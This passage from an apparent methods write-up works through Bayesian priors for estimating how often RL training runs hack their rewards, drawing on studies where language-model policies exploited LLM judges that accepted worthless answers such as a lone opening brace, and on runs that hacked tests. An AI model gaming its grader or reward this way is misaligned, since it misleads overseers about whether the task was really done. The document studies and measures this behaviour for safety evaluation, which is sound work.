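| Discount δ | Prior | Mean before any run | Mean after 0 of 3 | Mean after 1 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | Beta(2.6, 1.4) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
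| 0.5 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Raising δ from 0.1 to 1 hardly changes the prior mean but nearly doubles the estimate after three clean runs. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, which uses the same formula for clinical trials, warns that δ is important and can be difficult to elicit.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it. Suppose the source environment has exploit probability q and the new one has p. The mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse p predicts the source runs than q does:

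$$D=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The discount that gives the best average predictions is then

$$\delta^*=\frac{1}{1+2ND},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{1}{\delta^* N}=\frac1N+2D.$$

Let q be the exploit rate in the source environment, p the rate in the new one, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p). If D is zero, the weight δ on each source run is 1, and the researcher should pool the source runs with the new ones. If D is above zero, the source counts for at most 1/(2D) new runs, however many runs it contains. A source with q = 0.1 counts for at most 14 runs if p is 0.2, about 4 if p is 0.3, and 1.4 if p is 0.5.

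The two problem sets of Wong and colleagues show how low this limit can be. With the uniform prior, the posterior means are 0.58 for the easy set and 0.92 for the hard set. If these were the true probabilities, ten runs on one set would count as 1.1 to 1.5 runs on the other, depending on which set was the source. δ would then be between 0.11 and 0.15, so the second row of the table is the most defensible of the four.

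The formula requires p, the quantity being estimated. Reznik suggests estimating the mismatch from the spread among several sources, and shows that a rough estimate is enough, because doubling the best δ makes the new data only about 14% less probable on average. A more serious problem for RL is that the derivation assumes far more new observations than borrowed ones, whereas a researcher with three new runs has far more borrowed ones. The results for one or two borrowed runs are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates.

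Another option is to put a prior on δ and estimate it from the new runs. Chen and colleagues review several such methods, which aim to reduce bias from old data that conflict with new data. Reznik cites proofs that, in a common version, as the amount of data grows, the estimated δ goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all and doesn't reach 1 even if they agree perfectly. Three new runs also contain little information about δ, so it seems better to fix a few values in advance and show the result for each.

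### Matching a mean and a spread

With several source environments, the differences between them show how far one environment's p is likely to be from another's. Let m be the mean of the source probabilities and V their variance. A beta distribution with this mean and variance has

$$a+b=\frac{m(1-m)}{V}-1,\qquad a=m\,(a+b),\qquad b=(1-m)(a+b).$$

A standard example of this recipe, *moment matching*, uses tumour rates in laboratory rats. In 70 experiments, 263 of 1,725 untreated rats developed a tumour. In a 71st, 4 of 14 did. AM207 computes the tumour rate in each of the 70 experiments and finds a mean of 0.136 and a variance of 0.0106, which gives Beta(1.38, 8.75), a prior that carries as much weight as data from about ten rats. (R Documentation's *rats {BayesDA}* gives Beta(1.4, 8.6) for the same data, probably because it divides by 69 instead of 70 when computing the variance.) This prior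 lowers the estimate for the 71st experiment from the observed 0.29 to 0.22. Pooling all 1,725 rats would have lowered it to 0.15 and left the new experiment with almost no influence.

The recipe needs a correction, because the rates vary partly by chance. If each environment has n runs and the observed rates have variance S², then a better estimate is

$$V=\frac{nS^2-m(1-m)}{n-1}.$$

For the rat data, a version of this correction that allows for unequal group sizes attributes about half of the observed variance to chance. The prior then has the same weight as data from about 20 rats, and the estimate for the 71st experiment is 0.20.

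The correction is larger for training runs because each environment has so few of them. Suppose six source environments had five runs each, and that 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 of them were hacked. The mean rate is 0.2 and S² is 0.048. Without the correction, a + b is 2.3. With it, V is 0.02 and a + b is 7, so the prior is Beta(1.4, 5.6). If the counts were instead 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, the total would still be 6 of 30, but V would be 0.08 and a + b would be 1, so the prior would be Beta(0.2, 0.8). After three clean runs in the new environment, the posterior mean would be 0.14 with the first set of counts and 0.05 with the second.

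Moment matching can also fail outright. In the study by Golechha and colleagues, the four models had rates of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their variance is 0.33, but a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5 can have a variance of at most 0.25. At the other extreme, if each of the six environments had exactly one hacked run in five, the corrected V would be negative. Taken literally, that would mean that the environments don't differ and that the prior should have unlimited weight, but 30 runs are too few to support that conclusion.

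A fuller method gives a and b a prior and averages over their values. Chen and colleagues describe such *hierarchical models*, in which the parameters of the current and past datasets differ but come from a common distribution. The prior they imply for the new dataset is the *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, which a researcher can specify completely before seeing any new data. This prior accounts for the uncertainty about V that moment matching ignores, but with six environments the answer depends noticeably on the prior for V.

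### Why more runs in the same environments add little

Suppose the researcher somehow knew m and V exactly. The prior for a new environment would still be worth only m(1 − m)/V − 1 runs, because V describes how far the new p may lie from the average, and runs in other environments can't reveal that. In practice the researcher also has to estimate m. With J source environments of n runs each, the variance of the new p around the estimated mean is about

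$$V+\frac{V}{J}+\frac{m(1-m)-V}{nJ}.$$

More runs per environment shrink only the last term. More environments shrink the last two, and nothing shrinks the first. With m = 0.2 and V = 0.02, taken as known, the prior is worth the following:

| Source environments | Runs in each | Total source runs | Prior sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | 5.8 |
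| 60 | 5 | 300 | 6.7 |
| unlimited | any | unlimited | 7 |

So 300 runs spread over 60 environments are more informative than 3,000 runs in six. The table overstates the value of the second row, though, because 30 environments with one run each would give no information about V. A single run has a 20% chance of ending in a hack whether every environment has p = 0.2 or a fifth of them always hack and the rest never do. A lab building a record for future priors should train at least two runs in each environment and, after a handful, use any further computing time on new environments.

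Clinical researchers often face this limit when they want to replace some of a trial's control patients with data from earlier trials. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* identifies the variation between trials as the key parameter, which determines both the prior sample size and its upper bound. For multiple sclerosis, Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013) report that nine earlier trials with 1,936 control patients gave a prior worth about 45 patients, while five trials of a more homogeneous population, with only 412 patients, gave one worth about 63. The analogous choice for exploit runs is to build the prior from a few environments that closely match the new one rather than from a large mixed archive.

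### Turning an expert's judgement into a prior

When no comparable runs exist, someone with relevant experience can still inform the prior. Winkler and colleagues found it relatively easy to ask an expert for one or two percentiles and the prior mean, which is the chance that the event occurs on any one trial. Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance that a run of the new recipe hacks, and is 95% sure that p is below 0.3. The mean fixes b at 9a, so only a is unknown. The researcher can use a spreadsheet to try values of a until the 95th percentile of Beta(a, 9a) is 0.3. The result is about Beta(0.85, 7.65), which carries as much weight as 8.5 runs.

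Before using this prior, the researcher should tell the engineer what it implies. If the first three runs hacked, the estimate would rise only to 0.33. If the engineer would by then expect most runs to hack, their 95% judgement was overconfident.

For very rare events, an expert's mean and 95th percentile may not determine the prior. In the contrast-agent example of Winkler and colleagues, a prior of about Beta(0.22, 149) fits the radiologist's two answers as well as their Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients without a reaction, it gives a posterior mean and an upper bound about three times as high. For a fixed mean below 5%, the 95th percentile is close to the mean when the prior is very strong and close to zero when it is very weak. It is highest somewhere in between, so two priors can share the same mean and 95th percentile. Asking for a third number, such as the median, would settle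 which prior the expert holds. With means above 5%, a very weak prior has its 95th percentile near 1, and the ambiguity doesn't arise.

### A weak prior from public evaluation results

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test of a borrowed beta prior on AI data. The team entered a competition to predict how often an AI system succeeds on a benchmark, given at most 31 outcomes for that pair. Each observation is a single response, which suits a question about a finished system. In the comparison with training runs, each pair of system and benchmark corresponds to a training recipe, and each response to a run.

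They take the prior mean m from public results. For each earlier pairing, they compute a smoothed success rate, (S + ½)/(S + F + 1), from its S successes and F failures. They then average the rates so that each benchmark has equal weight, however many systems people have tested on it. A system whose name appears in at least two families of source benchmarks gets its own mean, and any other system gets the overall mean, 0.507. The prior sample size is always two. After s successes in n outcomes, the prediction is

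$$\frac{2m+s}{2+n}.$$

The source data contain 17.7 million responses, and the finished predictor gives them the weight of two.

The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over several amounts of revealed data, so lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The team reports that the predictor scored 0.188 in its single online evaluation, a 24.6% improvement. It scored 0.200 on a public set of 79 pairings, which the team had also used during development.

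Nearly all of this gain came from the new outcomes. With no outcomes revealed, the source mean scored 0.253 on the public set, slightly worse than always predicting 0.5. Across all amounts of revealed data, a prior mean of 0.5 scored 0.1996 and the source mean scored 0.2003. A mean of 0.5 with a prior sample size of two is the uniform prior, so the source mean, estimated from 17.7 million responses, did no better than the uniform prior on this set. Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that the source mean did not improve the average score. This is partly because 46 of the 79 pairings had to use the overall mean, which was almost 0.5.

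The small prior sample size did help. With the source mean, the score was 0.200 at a size of 2, compared with 0.209 at 8 and 0.229 at 32. A size of 0.5 was also worse, at 0.208. The team chose 2 from a comparison on development data, so these scores probably make it look slightly better than it is.

By their exact formula, changing the prior mean from m to m′ changes the prediction by 2|m − m′|/(n + 2). After 31 outcomes, even a change from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the prediction by only 0.05. After three outcomes, the same change moves it by 0.32, and most RL experiments have far too few outcomes to make the choice of mean unimportant. A badly wrong mean also hurt the overall score, which was 0.242 with a mean of 0.1. A source mean might be more useful for exploits than it was for the competition data if the true exploit rates lie far from 0.5, but the competition data can't show that.

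### Predicting exploits from a measured mechanism

A prior based on resemblance assumes that similar environments have similar p. A researcher can do better by measuring what makes p high or low. In the best example so far, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a language model judge's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict before training which of 14 such patterns a run would exploit.

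Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the policy's *propensity*, the share of its responses that show the pattern, by the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct. With 256 responses per step, the *exposure* is

$$x = 256\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate},$$

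the expected number of rewarded responses of that pattern in each step at the start of training. They measured propensity from 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one run, and false-positive rates on 471 problems.

The unmodified policy almost never produced the patterns, so they were planted before RL by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of them replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different share in each of three seeds.

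The 36 main runs divide as follows:

| Runs | Runs made | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns, hard problems, four core judges | 12 | 7 |
| Planted patterns, hard problems, three held-out judges | 9 | 5 |
| Planted patterns, easy problems, four core judges | 12 | 0 |
| No planted patterns, hard problems | 3 | 0 |

Of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, 13 had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other 8. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

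The split at 1.92 looks better than it is because Lyu and colleagues set the level at the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the core runs, so no core run below it could have counted against it. The nine held-out runs are a fairer test. Five of the six runs above the level were exploited, and none of the three below it were. The sixth run above the level had an exposure of 2.74 but was never exploited. Runs with the same seed also share a starting policy, so these nine runs provide somewhat less evidence than nine independent runs would.

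Runs with different seeds in this experiment are not pure replicates, because the seed also sets the doses. One core judge was exploited in 1 of 3 runs on hard problems. If these were three runs of one recipe, the posterior mean under the uniform prior would be 0.40. But only the run with the exploit had a highest exposure above 1.92. The three runs look more like two recipes with a low p and one with a high p, so no single value of p describes them. The same applies to the total of 12 in 21, which averages over recipes that differ in ways Lyu and colleagues measured.

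Once a researcher has measured exposure, the runs are no longer exchangeable, because the researcher can predict which runs are more likely to be exploited. This is a reason to borrow only from runs with similar exposure. Exposure alone is not enough, though, since patterns with exposures up to 9.4 were never exploited on easy problems. On those problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses early in training, so a rewarded exploit was one success among many and GRPO gave it little weight. On hard problems they accepted 19% to 23%, and each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the effect. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for this, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

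### An illustrative prior from exposure

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a researcher plans to train the same policy in the same way, on hard problems and for the same 300 steps, but with a new judge. An audit finds that the policy produces its most dangerous pattern in 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts that pattern on half of the problems. The exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.5 ≈ 0.38, well below 1.92.

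The researcher uses only the held-out runs as source data, because the core runs set the level, and counts each held-out run as half a run to allow for the shared starting policies and the new judge. Starting from a uniform prior, 0 of 3 runs finding an exploit gives Beta(1, 2.5). If the audit had found a propensity of 1.5% and an acceptance rate of 80%, the exposure would be 3.1, and 5 of 6 runs would give Beta(3.5, 1.5). A researcher who had measured nothing would have to use all nine held-out runs, which gives Beta(3.5, 3).

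| Basis for the prior | Prior | Mean before any run | Mean after 0 of 3 | Mean after 1 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior alone | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All held-out runs, 5 of 9 | Beta(3.5, 3) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Exposure below 1.92, 0 of 3 | Beta(1, 2.5) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Exposure above 1.92, 5 of 6 | Beta(3.5, 1.5) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The prior from all nine runs is worth more imaginary runs than either prior based on exposure, but it describes an average judge, and the researcher already knows that the current judge is different. The low-exposure prior is weak because only three runs support it. After three clean runs, it gives an upper bound on p of 0.42, compared with 0.53 under the uniform prior. Adding the five core runs below the level, also at half weight, would give Beta(1, 5) and a bound of 0.31, but those runs were clean partly by construction.

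The length of training still matters. Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. Extended to an exposure of 0.38, their fitted formula predicts that exploitation begins near step 750. This extrapolation may be wrong, because no pattern with an exposure that low was exploited in their main runs, but it is reason enough not to use Beta(1, 2.5) for a run of 1,000 steps.

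The level of 1.92 cannot be carried over to other environments either. In the running case, Qwen3-4B's hacking rate before training would have given an exposure of only about 0.23 even if every attempt had earned a reward, yet all 3 runs without a countermeasure hacked. The 1.92 level comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, judges that accept fixed strings, and patterns that the experimenters planted. A prior for test-tampering would need source runs with measured exposure from that kind of environment. Without them, the runs of Lyu and colleagues should get almost no weight (a discount factor close to zero).

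## Testing whether a borrowed prior fits the new runs

A prior borrowed from other environments, such as Beta(1, 19), gives a probability to every possible count of hacked runs in the new environment before training starts. Researchers can then check whether the observed count was very unlikely under the prior. Statisticians call such a mismatch *prior-data conflict*. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, describe it as a prior that puts most of its probability on values that the data all but rule out. They distinguish it from a wrong model, which here would mean runs that are not independent or do not share one p. More data cannot repair a wrong model but will eventually outweigh a wrong prior, although three runs may not be enough.

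### The predictive check

George Box argued in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) that a model has a predictive part, used to criticise it, and a posterior part, used for estimation. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, put criticism first because a posterior means little if the data fit the model badly. As an overall check, they calculate the probability, under the model and prior together, of getting data no more probable than the data observed.

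A low value can come from a bad prior or from a bad model. Evans and Moshonov therefore apply the check only to the count, which contains everything that independent runs with a shared p reveal about p. The predictive formula for further runs, with the prior's own a and b, gives the *beta-binomial* probability that j of n new runs find the exploit:

$$m(j)=\binom{n}{j}\,\frac{B(a+j,\;b+n-j)}{B(a,b)}.$$

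If k runs find it, the check adds up the probabilities of every count that was no more likely than k:

$$\text{tail probability}=\sum_{j\,:\,m(j)\le m(k)} m(j).$$

This is usually the chance of a count at least as extreme as k, but the definition also covers U-shaped priors, under which the least likely counts lie in the middle.

Evans and Moshonov try the check on a Beta(5, 20) prior, which has mean 0.2, with samples of ten trials. A sample drawn with a true rate of 0.9 had nine successes and a tail probability of about 0.0001. A sample drawn with a true rate of 0.25 had one success and a tail probability of 0.74, showing no sign of conflict.

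Comparing the observed fraction directly with the prior is simpler but exaggerates conflict when there are few runs. Under Beta(1, 19), the chance that p is at least one third is 0.05%, so one hack in three runs seems to conflict strongly with the prior. But a recipe with a much lower p can easily produce that result, and the chance of at least one hack in three runs under this prior is 14%.

### Transfers between hard and easy problems

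In Lyu and colleagues' runs with the four core judges, 0 of 12 found an exploit on easy problems and 7 of 12 did on hard ones. A researcher who started from a uniform prior and borrowed the easy runs at full weight would have a Beta(1, 13) prior for the hard problems.

When a is 1, the chance of at least k hacked runs has a short formula:

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n)=\binom{n}{k}\Big/\binom{n+b}{k}.$$

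Bayes' table shows why. One ball fixes p, and each ball to its left stands for a run that finds an exploit. The 12 balls for the clean runs all lie to its right. Twelve more balls stand for the hard runs, and at least seven of them land to the left of p's ball only if the seven leftmost of all 25 balls are new ones. The chance of that is 792 in 480,700, or about 0.0016. Using the hard runs to set the prior for easy problems fails as badly. They give Beta(8, 6), under which the probability of 0 exploits in 12 runs on easy problems is 0.0012, the lowest of any count.

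These figures are approximate because the 12 runs in each set share three starting policies. If a correlation of 0.5 cut each set to about five independent runs, the probability of seeing exploits in 3 of 5 runs after 0 of 5 would be 0.06, which is no longer very surprising. The true correlation was probably lower, since the three starting policies led to similar numbers of exploiting runs on hard problems (2, 3 and 2). Lyu and colleagues also paired runs that had the same judge and starting policy. In 7 of the 12 pairs only the hard run found an exploit, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.016).

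On hard problems, two of the four judges were exploitable in all three of their runs, one in a single run and the fourth in none. If all 12 runs shared one p, the seven exploitable runs would be equally likely to be any seven of the 12, whatever the prior. Only 36 of the 792 possible sets are split this unevenly between judges, a chance of 0.045. The split therefore tests the model's assumption of a shared p rather than the prior, and it suggests that p depended on the judge. Beta(1, 13) is at best a prior for the average over these four judges. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so the conflict shows that the prior didn't transfer, but difficulty may not be the reason.

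The unmonitored runs of Wong and colleagues show a milder conflict. On hard problems 10 of 10 runs hacked, and on easier ones 6 of 10 did. The hard problems give a Beta(11, 1) prior, under which the probability of six or fewer hacked runs out of ten is 0.035.

### Why three runs rarely raise an alarm

Both of those comparisons had at least ten runs on each side. With three new runs and a Beta(1, 19) prior, the probability of at least one hack is 3/22, or 0.14, and the probability of at least two is 3/231, or 0.013. If a researcher flags a mismatch only when the tail probability is below 0.05, one hack in three runs would not be flagged, even though the observed fraction is almost seven times the prior mean.

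The table gives the chance of an alarm for several true values of p:

| True p | 3 runs (alarm at 2 hacks) | 10 runs (alarm at 3 hacks) | 20 runs (alarm at 5 hacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 32% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 62% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If p is really 0.3, six times the prior mean, the check raises an alarm after three runs 22% of the time. All three runs are clean 34% of the time, which gives a posterior mean of 0.04 and no sign of a problem. Passing the check after three runs is therefore weak evidence that the prior fits.

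Weak priors are even harder to contradict. The low-exposure prior built from the held-out judges, Beta(1, 2.5), gives 3 of 3 a probability of 0.07, and the high-exposure prior, Beta(3.5, 1.5), gives 0 of 3 a probability of 0.06, so no result from three runs could flag either prior as a poor fit.

Some mismatches never cause a lasting alarm, however many runs a lab trains. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) report in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* that, as data accumulate, the tail probability approaches the prior probability of parameter values whose prior density is no higher than the true value's. Under Beta(1, 19) this limit is (1 − p)¹⁹. At p = 0.1 it is 0.135, so the check never settles on an alarm, and it shouldn't, because the prior gave a 13.5% chance that p was 0.1 or more. The limit falls below 0.05 only when p is above about 0.15. Nott and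 colleagues also stress that these probabilities measure surprise, not evidence.

A researcher could instead simulate new runs from the posterior and check whether they resemble the observed ones. Gelman and colleagues recommend this posterior predictive check for validating a model once the data are in. It is a poor test of a borrowed prior when there are few runs because it uses the data twice, as Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) point out in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*. The data are used first to update the prior and then to test the result, which makes them look less surprising. For example, if two of three runs contain hacks, a Beta(1, 19) prior becomes a Beta(3, 20) posterior. The probability of two or more hacks in three runs rises from 0.013 under the prior to 0.057 under the posterior, so the mismatch no longer shows up.

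Hjort and colleagues correct for this by calculating how often the prior would produce a posterior predictive value as low as the observed one. In this example, every extra hack lowers that value, so their correction gives exactly 0.013.

### Priors that never conflict

The uniform prior gives every count the same probability, so its tail probability is always 1 and no count can conflict with it. Evans and Moshonov regard this as a necessary property of a noninformative prior, but it is not a reason to prefer the uniform prior. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict and still bias the analysis. For any recipe, a uniform prior on p starts with even odds that most runs will hack, and passing the check doesn't support that assumption.

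The uniform prior's immunity also depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose a team trains runs until the first hack. Under the uniform prior, the tail probability after s clean runs is then 1/(s + 1), so 20 clean runs before the hack give 0.048, which is low enough to raise an alarm. Evans and Moshonov explain that a design that ends with a hack assumes the chance of a hack is above zero, while the uniform prior puts some probability on every interval next to zero.

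The choice of check matters too. Nott and colleagues prefer to measure how far the data move the posterior away from the prior, and to compare that with the movement expected under the prior. In one version of their check, when all n runs have the same outcome, the tail probability under the uniform prior is 2/(n + 1). That is 0.5 for three runs and 0.18 for ten, but 0.049 for forty, so a long clean record would count as a conflict with the uniform prior. They concede that this seems strange.

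### After a conflict

Evans and Moshonov think that adjusting the prior until the conflict goes away is hard to justify scientifically. Collecting more data is sounder, and they suggest stopping when the choice of prior no longer makes a practical difference. For a Beta(a, b) prior with a and b both at least 1, they show that the most probable value of p differs from its value under the uniform prior by at most

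$$\frac{a+b-2}{a+b+n-2}.$$

For Beta(1, 19), the largest possible difference after n runs is 18/(18 + n). Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 therefore takes 162 runs, or 1,944 GPU-hours in the running example.

*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) proposes replacing the prior with a weaker one that avoids the conflict. For training runs, one could keep a = 1 and lower b until the observed count is no longer surprising. If 3 of 3 runs find an exploit, b falls from 19 to 3 and the posterior mean rises from 0.17 to 0.57. But this uses the same runs twice, to choose the prior and to update it. The estimate of 0.57 also depends on the 0.05 cutoff, which is unrelated to the recipe.

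### Mixing the borrowed prior with a uniform one

A researcher can avoid choosing a new prior after the fact by allowing for a failed transfer in advance. A *mixture prior* gives weight w to the borrowed prior and the rest to a uniform prior:

$$\pi(p)=w\,\text{Beta}(a,b)+(1-w)\,\text{Beta}(1,1).$$

To update it, multiply both parts by the likelihood. Each part keeps its usual beta posterior, and the area under it shrinks by a factor equal to the probability that it gave to the observed count. That probability is m(k) for the borrowed part and 1/(n + 1) for the uniform part. Dividing by the total area gives the new weight on the borrowed part:

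$$w'=\frac{w\,m(k)}{w\,m(k)+(1-w)/(n+1)}.$$

The posterior mean is the average of the two posterior means with weights w′ and 1 − w′.

If the borrowed prior is Beta(1, 19) with weight w = 0.9 and all three runs hack, then m(3) is 1/1,540 and the uniform part gives 1/4. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.9 × 0.00065 = 0.0006 and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the borrowed prior's updated weight w′ is about 0.02. The posterior mean is then 0.02 × 0.17 + 0.98 × 0.80, or about 0.79.

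| Runs hacked | Probability under Beta(1, 19) | Weight on Beta(1, 19) afterwards | Mean, Beta(1, 19) alone | Mean, mixture | Mean, uniform alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.864 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.123 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The mixture responds gradually to the new runs, whereas the predictive check either raises an alarm or doesn't. One hack in three runs raises no alarm, but it lifts the mixture's estimate from 0.09 to 0.14. After three hacks in three runs, the borrowed runs have almost no effect on the estimate. After no hacks in three runs, the mixture's 95% upper bound is 0.14, close to the 0.13 that Beta(1, 19) gives alone.

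The mixture protects against a poorly fitting borrowed prior only if the new runs conflict with that prior. Three clean runs raise the weight on the borrowed prior from 0.90 to 0.97, because it predicted them better than the uniform prior did. If p is really 0.3, three runs will all be clean about a third of the time, and the mixture will then give the same falsely reassuring estimate as the borrowed prior alone. Ten runs would all be clean only 3% of the time.

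Egidi, in *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, applies the idea to two groups of 15 patients treated with the same drug. Six patients survived in the first group and one in the second. For the second group, the drug's estimated effect was beneficial under a prior taken from the first group, harmful under a vague prior, and in between under a mixture that gave the first group's prior a weight of 0.2. Egidi considers this compromise more reliable.

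A commenter objected that the mixture's answer depends on which group comes first, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer in either order. The objection also applies to training runs. Suppose one environment has 0 of 18 hacked runs and another has 3 of 3. With the first as the source, the mixture estimates p in the second as 0.79. With the second as the source, it estimates p in the first as 0.05. Pooling all 21 runs gives 0.17 in either order. The two mixture estimates are consistent if they describe different recipes, which may have different values of p, so a mixture is suitable for borrowing from another recipe. If all 21 runs come from one recipe, there is only one p, and the researcher should pool them instead.

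### Choosing the starting weight

The weight w is the researcher's probability, before the new runs, that the borrowed prior suits the new recipe. It is a prior choice like any other. Egidi lists a proper, automatic way of setting such weights among the questions he found unanswered in the literature. Its effect depends on the count:

| Starting weight on Beta(1, 19) | Mean before any run | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Clean runs to claim p below 0.1 |
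|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 28 |

Any weight between 0.5 and 0.99 gives a low estimate if none of the 3 new runs finds an exploit and a high one if all 3 do. If 2 of them do, the estimate ranges from 0.21 to 0.58 depending on the weight, so a researcher can't report a single estimate without justifying that choice.

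A direct question may help to set it. The two parts have equal weight after k of n when

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n+1)\,m(k)}.$$

For Beta(1, 19) and three runs, this threshold weight is 0.67 after one hack, 0.95 after two and 0.997 after three. Before training starts, a colleague can ask the developer how many hacks out of three would make them stop trusting the older environments. An answer of one implies a weight below 0.67, and an answer of two implies a weight between 0.67 and 0.95. Many developers would probably say two, which is consistent with a weight of 0.9.

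A lab that has borrowed priors before can also use its own record to set the weight. If one in ten of its borrowed priors conflicted with later runs, a weight of 0.9 is reasonable for a new environment that resembles the old ones. A known difference from the old environments should lower the weight. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, priors failed when moved from hard problems to easy ones and from easy to hard, so 0.9 would be too high for a recipe whose problems are much harder than those in the source environments.

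Lowering the weight adds little computing time if the recipe is as safe as the borrowed prior suggests. In the running case, moving from full trust in Beta(1, 19) to a weight of 0.5 means that four more clean runs, or 48 GPU-hours, are needed to claim that p is below 0.1. Dropping the borrowed prior altogether would require 18 more.

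## How informative priors are misused, and what a report should show

A prior worth 20 runs saves a lot of computing time, so a developer who wants to use a recipe has a reason to find such a prior. Researchers can make most of the errors below in good faith. These errors usually leave traces that a reader can check.

### Choosing the prior after seeing the runs

After 0 exploits in 3 runs, the upper bound on p is 0.53 under the uniform prior and 0.13 under Beta(1, 19). A researcher who picks between them at that point will be drawn to Beta(1, 19), because it gives the stronger claim and the clean runs were more probable under it. But that choice uses the three runs twice, once to pick the prior and once to update it. If the researcher found the two priors equally plausible before training, a mixture with weight 0.5 on each describes that view, and its upper bound after the same runs is 0.31.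 Reporting 0.13 hides the fact that the researcher was initially unsure which prior to use.

Choosing a prior after seeing the results can also exaggerate the effect of a countermeasure. In the running example, the uniform prior gives posterior means of 0.80 without a countermeasure and 0.20 with the probe penalty. If the researcher switches to Beta(1, 19) for the second set-up only, the 0.20 becomes 0.04, and the apparent reduction grows from 0.60 to 0.76. A reader should be suspicious when the prior changes between rows of a table without a stated reason, or when no dated record shows that it was chosen before the runs.

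Sometimes a surprising count reveals a mistake in the prior. In the comments on *The Prior*, his blog post about how analysts build and check priors, Keith O'Rourke worries that "publication hunters" will adjust a prior to get the most publishable result. He thinks anyone who had to make such an adjustment should have less confidence in the posterior. Another commenter would accept making the prior much broader after a surprise, but hesitates to move it to a new location. For training runs, that would mean replacing Beta(1, 19) with a prior closer to uniform and reporting the results from both.

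### Leaving out unfavourable sources

The six source environments had five runs each, of which 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 hacked. With their moment-matched prior, Beta(1.4, 5.6), if 0 of 3 runs hack in a new environment, the posterior mean is 0.14 and the upper bound is 0.35.

Suppose the researcher drops the environment with three hacks because its grader was "unusual". The mean rate of the other five falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The variance of their rates is 0.012, below the 0.021 expected from chance alone, so the sources appear to agree perfectly. A researcher who accepts this apparent agreement might count all 25 remaining runs in full, which gives Beta(3, 22). After 0 of 3, the mean is then 0.11 and the upper bound is 0.22. Most of the distortion comes from the increase in prior sample size from 7 to 25.

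Leaving out an environment can be legitimate, for example because it used a different model family, as long as the researcher wrote the exclusion rule without looking at the counts and applied it to the clean environments too. A reader can check this only with a list of every environment the lab trained on. Close agreement among the sources is a weaker sign of selective exclusion, because five environments often agree by luck.

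### Sources that exist because the exploit appeared

Even a researcher who uses every published source can get a biased prior. The makers of an environment have little to write about if no run hacks it, so environments with exploits are overrepresented among the published ones.

Suppose that p varies between environments as Beta(1, 4), with mean 0.20, and that every team trains three runs. In 4/7 of the environments, no run hacks. The other 3/7 average 1.4 hacks in three runs, a rate of 0.47. If only those are published, a prior built from the literature would have more than twice the correct mean.

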